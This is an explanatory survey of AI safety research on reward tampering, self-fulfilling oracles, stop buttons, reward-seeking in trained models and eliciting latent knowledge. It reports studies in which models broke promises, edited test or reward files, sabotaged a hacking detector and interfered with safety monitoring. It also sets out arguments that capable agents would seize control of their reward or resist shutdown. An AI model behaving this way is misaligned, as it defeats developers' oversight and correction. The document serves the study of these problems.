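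In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user changes the weights predicts that under this policy they would be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, so it gathers diamonds. If the safe policy were instead to stand still at the start, the hypothetical weights would remain reversed and the agent would gather rocks. The designers therefore have to choose a safe policy under which people would give the right corrections.

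The diagram is again a twin network, with one copy of the world for the agent's real actions and one for the safe policy. If the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for its real reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. This is usually desirable, since it gives the agent a reason to seek honest corrections, but the agent might also interrogate its user by force. A TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to do either, but it can't plan ahead for corrections.

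The agent may also ignore a correction that people would not have made under the safe policy. For example, a user might forbid a dangerous shortcut after seeing a robot take it. The safe policy never takes the shortcut, so the hypothetical reward function might not include the ban.

The hypothetical course of events never happens, unlike an erasure event, so the log can't contain the reward function that would have resulted. The objective therefore refers to a latent state. The agent has to infer that function from a causal model, which works only if people's corrections follow the same learnable rules in the actual and hypothetical worlds. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore possible changes to this learning process when it plans. If the inference causes problems, users can then switch the agent to its current reward function without giving it an incentive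 to resist.

### Erasures that happen only in a plan

Holtman's counterfactual planning removes the need to erase real answers. An agent learns a model of the real world, and its designers change part of that model. The agent finds the action that works best in this altered "planning world" and carries it out in the real one. For an oracle, the designers change the model so that people in the planning world always see a blank screen. The oracle chooses the answer that best predicts what happens there, and real people then read it.

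This avoids erasing answers but makes learning harder, because the oracle's records contain no blank screens. In the profit example, every record shows a profit that followed a published forecast. From these records, an oracle could learn that profit equals 4.2 + 0.6 × prediction. If it treated a blank screen as a prediction of 0, it would estimate a profit of 4.2, when the right answer is 6. Holtman notes that occasional real erasures would solve this problem. Alternatively, the oracle could learn from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since they would learn as little about the present question from that answer as from a blank screen.

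Holtman uses the same method for a stop button. In the planning world, pressing the button has no effect on the agent, so the agent gains nothing directly by preventing people from pressing it, but it can still gain indirectly. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips might plan to threaten people into helping, and its model might predict that threats work better if it first blocks their access to the button.

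### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Other researchers look for forecasts that remain true after people have read them, called self-consistent forecasts or fixed points. In the profit example, the self-consistent forecast is 10.5. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, even though exactly one self-consistent forecast exists.

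For example, suppose the probability of an event is 10% plus 0.6 times the probability the oracle announces. The self-consistent forecast is 25%, because 10% + 0.6 × 25% = 25%.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.19 |

A forecast of 0% is wrong, but it earns the oracle a better score because announcing it makes the event rarer and therefore easier to predict. For yes-or-no events, the 2023 paper constructs scoring rules that make such errors as small as the designer likes.

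*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters. If two equally good forecasters each receive their own score minus the other's, making an event easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither gains.

Another difficulty is that several forecasts may be self-consistent. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would make itself true, although 80% would be unstable. An oracle that picks one of these also decides how likely the startup is to succeed, and a capable system could learn to use that freedom for its own ends.

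Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a set of values, chosen by a fixed rule. Let f(C′) be the probability of success if readers adopt the set C′ as their answer. The oracle reports the smallest set C for which

C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C}.

Whatever part of the answer readers adopt, the result stays in the set. Such a set always exists and always includes the probability that applies if the oracle gives no information. For a simple question about a probability, if the reactions meet a mild condition, the answer is an interval from the no-information value to the self-fulfilling value that repeated announcements would lead to. If the startup had a 30% chance without any forecast, the interval would be 10% to 30%. A variant that includes every self-consistent value would give 10% to 90%. In the profit example, the rule would give an interval from 6, the counterfactual oracle's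 answer, to 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer.

The oracle has less freedom under this rule, but it has to estimate how people would react to every set it might report, whereas a counterfactual oracle only has to predict what happens when they read nothing. Heitzig also notes that proper scoring rules are hard to apply to forecasts that are sets, so developers can't simply train the oracle on its score.

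*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates the forecast from the choice of what to publish. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its answers never influence its current training or the choice between versions of it. It can still estimate what would follow from each possible announcement. Separate code then decides what to publish, using rules that people can inspect, and it can select the safer answer when several are self-consistent. The choice that worries Heitzig remains, but this code makes it instead of the predictor. In the profit example, the predictor would estimate the effect of each forecast and the code would find 10.5.

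Bengio and colleagues also prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but not to honest mistakes or misuse. The case that C and R are both small rests only on informal arguments about how training works.

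## Whether trained models follow the incentives of their objective

Most of the results so far describe an agent that maximizes its objective. Developers can't build such an agent directly, so they train a neural network on feedback, and the network may end up pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish outer alignment, which concerns the training process and what it rewards, from inner alignment, which concerns the resulting model. They analyze only outer alignment.

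### The objective, the updates and the learned goal

Whether a trained model will tamper depends on three questions:

- What does the objective reward? Causal influence diagrams help to answer this.
- What do the training updates reinforce? This also depends on the learning algorithm and on what the model happens to try during training.
- What does the finished model pursue? This becomes visible in situations that training did not cover.

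In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the objective rewards an agent for covering its lens. If the agent never reaches the fake-diamond tile during training, the updates reinforce only pushing the real diamond. The trained agent might pursue diamonds in the goal area, pictures of diamonds, or reward, because all three goals would have led to the same actions during training. They would lead to different actions only once the agent discovered the tile.

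The learning algorithm can also cause updates to diverge from the objective. For example, two versions of Q-learning with decoupled approval learned different policies from the same feedback.

### Reward as a training signal

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that a trained model does not aim at reward. In policy-gradient training, the reward only determines how much more or less likely an action becomes, so the network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or have any concept of it. Reward strengthens whatever computation produced the action, and that computation may have been directed at something other than reward.

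Training also can't reinforce an action the model never takes. Suppose the model gets a reward of 10 for tampering and 1 for honest work, but tampers only once in 10,000 attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it never tampers, in which case the higher reward has no effect on the updates. Theorems that guarantee that training finds the highest-reward policy usually assume that the agent tries every action again and again, which no agent in the real world can do.

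Turner's main example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin. A person rewards it by pressing a button each time, which strengthens its habits of noticing and picking up rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward. If it pressed the button itself, further training would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and ignores rubbish, so pressing the button is a bad plan by the goals it has already learned. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function for the same reason, and the robot might likewise resist correction.

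A common objection is that training selects models for high reward, so the resulting models should aim at reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people mostly pursue other things. Training also selects for pursuing anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal.

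Turner has since withdrawn one part of the argument, the 2022 expectation that a model would learn other goals before it had any concept of reward. Language models are pretrained on text about reward and machines that pursue it, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still expects that ordinary training won't produce a model that primarily pursues its reward signal.

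### The case that capable models will seek reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about an idealized agent that learns its goal from its observations. When people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that the act of sending it satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

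The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows the number to an agent, which tries to maximize it. As with BoMAI's typed and stored rewards, the number on the box and the number in front of the camera both fit all past rewards. The agent can test which one determines its reward by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the agent receives 1 while the box shows 0.4, the reward follows the number in front of the camera. The agent then has a reason to keep a 1 there forever, and to use ever more energy to protect the camera.

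This argument assumes an agent that plans ahead to maximize reward and is willing to experiment. Turner agrees that such an agent would take control of its reward, but questions whether training a neural network produces one. The magic box example doesn't settle this.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that training strengthens any motive that leads to well-rewarded behaviour, and that very different motives can produce that behaviour equally well. One way to tell these motives apart is an honest test, in which developers openly offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated environment.

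| What the model pursues | Why it scores well in training | Likely response to an honest test, if the model believes the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current task | It works out what will score well | Takes the reward, even though developers will notice |
| A long-term goal that needs power | A high score keeps it in use | Refuses, to avoid being replaced |
| A mixture of narrower drives | Each drive suits some kind of task | Depends on the drives |

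The table omits the goal the developers intended because pursuing it earns the most reward only if the reward is accurate. If some tests are mistaken, for instance, a model that passes every test, including the mistaken ones, will earn more than one that writes correct code.

The main reason to expect reward-seeking is that it helps on every kind of task. A model that can work out what the grader rewards will score well even on unfamiliar tasks, where narrow habits don't help, so training on each new kind of task strengthens reward-seeking. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post about toy models of reward-seeking, adds that reasoning about reward might help a model find good strategies sooner. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is simpler than scheming for a long-term goal, because it doesn't require reasoning about why a high score is useful. It also says that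 reward-seeking is far from certain to emerge.

These arguments describe tendencies, and training may stop long before it produces the best-scoring motive. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have increased their reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI system's reflection might change its motives.

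### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party prefers the opposite.
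2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far behaviour moved with the grader's supposed preference.

The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences, because when earlier versions described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it.

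The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, which included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

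| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second task, where the model could falsify a report. They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in some sets and uncertain in others.

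Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, changing which kind of loop the grader was said to prefer shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the reward-hacking version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that one behaviour.

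This is the best current evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader against its developers' wishes, and it counts against the strongest form of Turner's claim. When the late checkpoint believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up on the task, even though the documents said the leadership wanted it done. But the tasks were short, and o3 provides only one training run. The method also partly failed one check, in which a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The results don't show whether the models would tamper with the grader as well as follow its preferences, or whether they pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

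A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it follows the incentives of its objective either. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about being graded.

### Training reinforces what the model finds

The gridworld experiments in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* show that whether a model follows the incentives of its objective depends heavily on what it tries. In one environment, the designers want a boat to complete laps, and they reward it for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The boat can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. The researchers recorded both the observed reward and a hidden score for the intended task.

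| Model | What it did | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with no training on the task | Completed laps | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | Went back and forth | About 22 | About 0 |

Laps earned about as much observed reward as the loop, so the objective gave the trained models almost no incentive to prefer the loop. But the models found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap, and training reinforced the loop. An incentive analysis comparing the two strategies would not have predicted this result.

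In another environment, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, although the designers never want the agent to take it. Here the models did follow the incentive. Before training, their observed reward and hidden score were both near the minimum. After training, the largest model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although the researchers had to stop that run early.

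The environment closest to input tampering has tomato plants that need water and a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The researchers tested existing models on it without further training and without describing the goal or the reward. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, which suggests that it used the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both, so the bucket never inflated its reward. Because the two models had the same objective and the same opportunity to tamper, their different behaviour must have come from what they had learned before the test. The scores don't show whether GPT-5-mini understood what the bucket did.

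### Tampering that nothing rewarded

A habit that was rewarded in some tasks can also appear in tasks where it isn't rewarded. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They rewarded a language model for flattery and then for more serious kinds of gaming, and finally gave it access to a file that appeared to define its reward. The model edited the file in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, although they had never rewarded it for doing so. This shows that the habit can spread to reward tampering, but it rarely did in this model.

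In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a stronger effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating, and it learned to cheat. When the researchers later asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of trials, although no one had rewarded sabotage.

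The same experiments show that identical rewards can produce different goals. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but showed much less of the other bad behaviour. A causal influence diagram of the objective would look the same in both cases. The researchers had given the model knowledge of the hacks, so the experiments show that such training can have these effects but don't establish how often it does.

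A model can even corrupt its feedback without pursuing any goal. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, raters compare pairs of a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training maximizes the predicted reward. They first trained a language model to link answer quality with an irrelevant word. When a prompt contained "can you", the model tended to give either a good answer that included the word "AI" or a poor answer that did not.

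GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. When answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the comparisons recorded only which answer it preferred, not the reason.

A simplified reward model shows the consequence. Suppose it scores answers as

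score = q × quality + b × keyword,

where quality and keyword are each 0 or 1. If every preferred answer has both and every rejected answer has neither, the data reveal only the sum q + b. The values q = 4 and b = 0 fit as well as q = 2 and b = 2, and with the second pair, adding the word "AI" helps a poor answer as much as improving it.

Training on the real reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. The same procedure also amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and talk of self-preservation when the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers. The bias did not grow when good and poor answers differed little in quality. Some reward models designed to resist such errors failed to slow the bias, and those that slowed it also lost much of the improvement in quality.

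By the definition used here, this is reward-function tampering, because the model's answers changed the feedback that trained its reward model. But nothing rewarded the model for doing so. The reward model was already fixed when the final training began, so a diagram of that stage has no path from the answers to the reward model. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

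Outside such experiments, the cause of a model's interference may be unclear. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had interfered with their safety monitoring during routine tasks, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

### What removing an incentive changes

A model may therefore tamper when its objective gives it no incentive to, and it may leave its reward process alone when its objective rewards tampering. How much developers can rely on this restraint depends on its cause. A model that has never tried a hack may adopt it after finding it once. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to check may stop when it believes nobody is checking. In the off-switch gridworld of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score for not resisting interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.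 It walked into the tile and, once shut down, concluded that it had collected the object.

Removing the incentive is still useful because training then stops reinforcing tampering when it occurs. This is why the MONA agent that started out blocking the camera unlearned the habit. But the benefit is limited to the training from which the incentive was removed. A model that learned to seek high scores from graders in one company's coding tasks could keep that motive when it is later trained as an assistant with decoupled approval. The later training might weaken the motive or leave it unchanged.

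Some designs could also try to shape the goal the model learns. Redwood Research suggests that MONA might produce a model that cares only about the return from its current action, and that such a model would have little chance of seizing control with a single action. Developers could then set the approval to zero when they use the model, so that every action serves the final reward. The objective would again reward multi-step hacking, so safety would depend entirely on the model having learned the narrower goal.

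Developers would need to test whether a model pursues reward. An honest offer of reward can expose such a model, provided the model believes the offer. If developers then train the model until it passes the test, it may learn to disbelieve such offers while still pursuing reward.

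## The argument that objectives on observations still depend on hidden states

The designs described so far try to prevent tampering without naming a hidden fact in the objective. A short argument suggests that hidden facts come back in some other way:

1. Some honest situations and some tampered ones produce the same observations.
2. An objective defined on observations gives both the same score.
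3. If an agent prefers the honest situation, the preference must therefore come from something other than the objective.

The argument shows only that a design that prevents tampering must rely on something besides the score, not that an agent will tamper. People disagree about whether relying on something else amounts to knowing the hidden fact.

### Two plans and one picture

Suppose the gridworld with fake diamonds had four real diamonds on the board. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest picture of the goal area. The agent can push all four diamonds into the goal area, which takes 3 units of time and energy, or tape four fakes to its lens, which takes 1.

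| Plan | Diamonds in the picture | Cost | Reward minus cost | Real diamonds in the goal area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Fake | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The picture adds 4 to both scores, so the fake scores 2 higher only because it costs 2 less. A larger reward doesn't help, since at 10 points per diamond the fake would still score 39 to the other plan's 37. If the plans cost the same, the agent would be indifferent between them.

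The designers need to change the difference in value between the two plans by more than 2. They could make the lens so hard to reach that doing so subtracts more than 3 from the fake plan's value. They could send an inspector to the goal area with probability q and cancel the reward if there are no diamonds. The fake plan would then be worth 4(1 − q) − 1, which is less than 1 when q is above one half. Or they could subtract a penalty of more than 0.5 for each of the four recorded visits to the fake-diamond tile. Each remedy uses information that is not in the picture, such as what the inspector finds or what the tile does.

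### Recorded actions

The penalty works because the log contains more than the picture. If the log records every action, two different plans never produce the same log, so the first premise is false for those plans. History-based rewards depend on this difference between logs.

The premise still holds for two worlds in which the same actions have different effects. Suppose the designers don't know whether visiting a tile adds a fake diamond to the picture or wipes dirt off the lens. The agent visits the tile four times, and four diamonds appear in the picture. The log is the same in both worlds, so the designers can't tell from it whether to penalize the visits.

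The best-known version of the diamond-in-a-vault example has this difficulty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that runs a building full of sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. One model predicts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions that lead to a video people would like. People can read the list of actions, but it may be too complicated for them to see that it replaces the diamond with a copy.

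Friedl and Ward give the similar example of a drone that sends its operator all its camera and laser scanner data. The operator has the same data as the drone but can't read the laser measurements, so the drone may know much more about the shapes around it. People can therefore have a complete log and still have trouble interpreting it.

The first premise also fails in worlds so simple that each observation matches exactly one state. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* points out that many toy agents operate in such worlds, so their utility could be defined equally well on observations or on the environment. A design's success in such a world is weak evidence that it would work in a vault.

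### Sensors that are hard to fake

Designers could also make honest and tampered situations look different by adding sensors. Christiano and colleagues think having many cameras watch one another is sensible but not enough to rely on, because it may fail against a system that carries out sophisticated plans. They also think it unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Everitt and colleagues likewise doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable.

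In the two-plan example, the cost of the honest plan depends mainly on the task, while the cost of the fake depends on how good the agent is at faking. Suppose the designers hire testers, and the lowest-cost fake the testers find costs 5. This shows only that faking costs at most 5. A more capable agent might find a fake that costs 2, which would again be less than the honest plan. The test is more informative about agents that are no better at faking than the testers.

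### Removing the motive without spotting the fake

Some designs never distinguish the two situations. Suppose the designers train the agent with MONA, and the overseer sees no point in visiting the fake-diamond tile. The agent then gets no reward for visiting it, even if the overseer doesn't know that the tile produces fakes.

Decoupled approval can similarly cancel the average effect of undetected tampering. These designs are counterexamples to a stronger version of the argument, in which an agent can learn to avoid a tampered situation only after someone recognizes the tampering.

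MONA and decoupled approval don't refute the argument as stated, because the preference still comes from outside the observations. In MONA, it comes from the overseer's forecast and the decision to drop later rewards. The guarantee for decoupled approval holds only if tampering changes the feedback on every query by the same amount. We can't check this from the log, because it contains only the sum of the true approval and the corruption.

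But for decoupled approval, the designers need to know one general fact about how the feedback can go wrong, whereas to tell real diamonds from fakes they would need to know a new hidden fact in every run.

### The pointers problem

If the designers must supply something beyond the observations anyway, they might try to define the objective in terms of real diamonds. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why this is hard. People mostly care about things they infer from their senses, such as trees or the happiness of others, and they want these things to be real, not just look real. In Wentworth's terms, human values are a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world.

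The pointers problem is to find which variables in the environment, or in another model, correspond to those latent variables, and to express the correspondence as an objective an AI system can use. A latent variable may have no counterpart. For example, someone may value the happiness of ghosts, and it isn't clear what an AI system should do about this if there are no ghosts. Trees are easier because they form a repeated pattern that helps to predict the world, and even an alien with very different concepts could recognize that pattern. Diamonds are probably more like trees than ghosts, but the designers would still have to find the pattern in a particular learned model.

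Wentworth considers two ways for an AI system to learn values without solving this problem. It could show people pictures of possible worlds and ask them to rank the pictures. If mass killings are visible in only some of the pictures, people give those a low rank, and the system may learn that they want killings kept out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, much as an approval-directed agent would. People would have to predict what the actions lead to. They may lack the time or an accurate enough model of the world to do this, and some actions may involve things missing from their model, as genetic engineering would have been for people a thousand years ago.

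In a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski adds that a perfect model of human judgement would not be enough. A system that searched for options using such a model would find those that look best to people, which may not be the best.

Demski's earlier work on stable pointers to value separates this problem from the one that Dewey's observation-utility maximizer solves. The maximizer has no reason to replace its utility function, but its design doesn't help the designers choose that function. If the function counts diamonds in the picture, the maximizer still prefers the fake plan.

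### Asking the model what it knows

We could also ask the model whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues argue that the vault's prediction model must represent tampering in some way, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show after someone has tampered with it. They call getting a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge."

Their first proposal adds a part to the model, the reporter, that answers questions using the model's internal calculations. People train the reporter on simple situations in which they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also be honest in situations they don't understand. Two reporters would do equally well in training:

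- The direct translator converts what the model knows into human terms. If the model records what is at every position in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the reporter that simulates a person disagree only when the person would be fooled. The three-step argument therefore applies to reporters as well as plans. The training score depends on people's answers, so both reporters get the same score. If training produces the direct translator, the reason must be something other than the score. It might be the learning algorithm, if translating turns out to be simpler than simulating a person.

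If people sometimes make mistakes in training, the human simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistakes. Friedl and Ward prove a version of this result. They call an agent robustly capable if it chooses the best policy for its objective however the environment's probabilities change. If the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a robustly capable agent may give the evaluator's answers but won't necessarily do so.

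One of their examples is an agent that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if an engineer labels every training example correctly, the agent may learn to predict either the truth or the engineer's opinion. The two predictions differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find.

The second theorem applies only to training strategies that don't favour honest agents over other capable ones. The proofs also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the pointers problem. That problem is separate from dishonesty, since a system could share people's concepts and still learn to say what they expect to hear.

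A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, focuses on distinguishing two cases in which the model predicts the same video, one because the diamond stays and the other because someone tampers with the cameras. Detectors for unusual internal activity have so far worked on some models and tasks but not others.

### When the agent can't tell reward from what it reports

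Cohen and colleagues (2022) argue that the agent faces the same ambiguity as the designers. Either the number on the magic box or the number its camera records could explain its past rewards. Once the agent tests both explanations, it learns that the camera's number determines its reward.

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the six assumptions behind the argument. The first four lead to tampering, and the last two make it catastrophic.

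| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | A system for one narrow task may do well without such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Cohen has designed an agent that does not |
| It has no strong initial preference for the explanation its designers intended | For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than an explanation that includes a computer on Earth |
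| It can test the explanations cheaply | A myopic agent would spend a large share of the rewards it cares about on the test |
| Its possible actions are varied enough for it to take lasting control of its reward | An agent with few possible actions |
| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | Equally capable agents might hold each other back, though Cohen expects them to cooperate |

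The third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and testing the explanations costs the agent one step's reward. If the camera's number turns out to matter, the agent can earn 1 instead of 0.4 in each of the N steps that remain. The test is worthwhile if

p × 0.6 × N > 0.4,

where p is the probability the agent gives to the camera explanation. With five steps left, p has to be above 13%. With a million steps left, about one in 1.5 million is enough. Designers who want to prevent the test by making the agent favour the intended explanation therefore need a much stronger preference if the agent plans far ahead.

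One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and signalling to the agent that this is not the reward. Cohen replied that if people gave the signal by pressing a button, the agent could change the camera explanation to "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". This fits the new data just as well and is only slightly more complicated. Many such complications might make the agent ignore the camera explanation, and Cohen would like researchers to study this. BoMAI's penalty for models that use more memory has a similar purpose. In both cases the preference for the intended explanation comes from how the agent weighs explanations, because the rewards can't provide it.

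Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) offers a different reply, arguing that training need not produce a reward optimizer. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A later note limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world.

Cohen answers that to do well in one unfamiliar video game after another, an agent must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. The agent can then interfere with that observation. Cohen also says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent, one with a very strong preference for a particular explanation.

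This answer is convincing for agents that learn new goals as they work, but less so for a system that has learned one kind of task and keeps doing it. Turner's reply is also compatible with the three-step argument. A trained agent prefers real diamonds because its training happened to reinforce that preference, and a score based on the picture would have reinforced a preference for pictures equally well.

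In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter ask researchers to design agents that violate the assumptions. Several designs already do, including myopic training and oracles that can only choose from a short list of answers.

### Learning the intended reward directly

Everitt and colleagues describe a direct learning agent as one that explicitly tries to maximize the intended reward function, which it never observes, and treats everything its user says or does as evidence about that function. The agent can't tamper with the intended function because it isn't stored anywhere the agent can reach.

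The agent could still tamper with the evidence. Everitt and colleagues adapt their three assumptions about reward functions to the user's data, so that the data influence the world only through the agent, reveal nothing about how the world will change, and do not themselves affect the reward. Under these assumptions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, an agent that knows its user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, and it learns nothing from a source it knows to be unreliable.

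All this depends on the likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of evidence under each possible intended function. Suppose the agent thinks diamonds and rocks are equally likely to be the goal, and the user names the right one 90% of the time. If the user says "rocks", the agent becomes 90% sure that rocks are the goal.

The example changes if there is also a tile that makes the message read "rocks" whatever the user wants. An agent with a correct likelihood knows the message would be the same in either case, so its belief that the user wants rocks stays at 50%. If the designers left the tile out of the likelihood, an agent that steps on it becomes 90% sure that the user wants rocks. It had no incentive to deceive itself, but it now pursues the wrong goal in half of the cases.

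The agent can't learn the likelihood from experience, so the designers have to supply it. One proposal derives it from the assumption that users are roughly rational, choosing an action more often the better it serves the task. But a message the agent has altered doesn't reflect a user's choice, so this assumption doesn't help determine the message's likelihood. A wrong likelihood can also make the agent dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

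Some of the evidence may never exist because, as Wentworth points out, people's choices don't reveal how much they value things they can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

### Freezing a variable or inferring one

Everitt and colleagues divide their designs by how they keep a sensitive variable out of the agent's control. Some use the current version of the variable to judge the future, and others rely on a latent variable that the agent can't influence, but history-based rewards do neither.

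| Design | What it freezes at its current version | Latent variable outside the agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimization | The reward function | None |
| Belief-based rewards | The agent's predictive model | None |
| Direct learning | The process that learns the reward | The intended reward function |
| Counterfactual reward function | The process that learns the reward | The function that would have resulted from a safe policy |

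Designers who freeze a variable have to deal with time-inconsistency. Latent variables avoid this but are harder to specify and take more computation to optimize.

Freezing a variable protects it from influence but adds no information about the world. A frozen function that counts diamonds in the picture still gives both plans 4 points. A frozen predictive model may contain the missing information, but the designers have to find the part of it that represents the diamond. Direct learning doesn't provide the information either, since an agent that knows it should collect real diamonds still needs a way to tell whether it has them.

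The difference between naming a hidden variable and avoiding it is also smaller than it looks. A direct learning agent acts on its expected reward given the log. An engineer who had the agent's prior and likelihood could compute that expected reward without knowing the intended function. The likelihood contains the designers' beliefs about the hidden variable, so other people can examine them. In a design based on approval, similar beliefs are less visible because they are part of the decision to trust the overseer.

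### Whether moving the hidden state helps

One response is that these designs still depend on hidden states, but through the designers' assumptions instead of the objective. A counterfactual oracle is safe only if nobody reads an erased answer, and an approval-trained agent is safe only if nobody has manipulated its overseer. The reward doesn't show whether either assumption holds. A capable agent that can't gain by faking the diamond might gain by making one of these assumptions false.

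The other response is that moving the hidden state is progress, because designers can check or enforce some assumptions much more easily than they can find a diamond in a learned model. Engineers can disconnect an oracle's screen before the oracle answers. They can read a decoupled-approval agent's code to confirm that it draws its query independently of its action. These checks cover every run, while the diamond can move at any moment.

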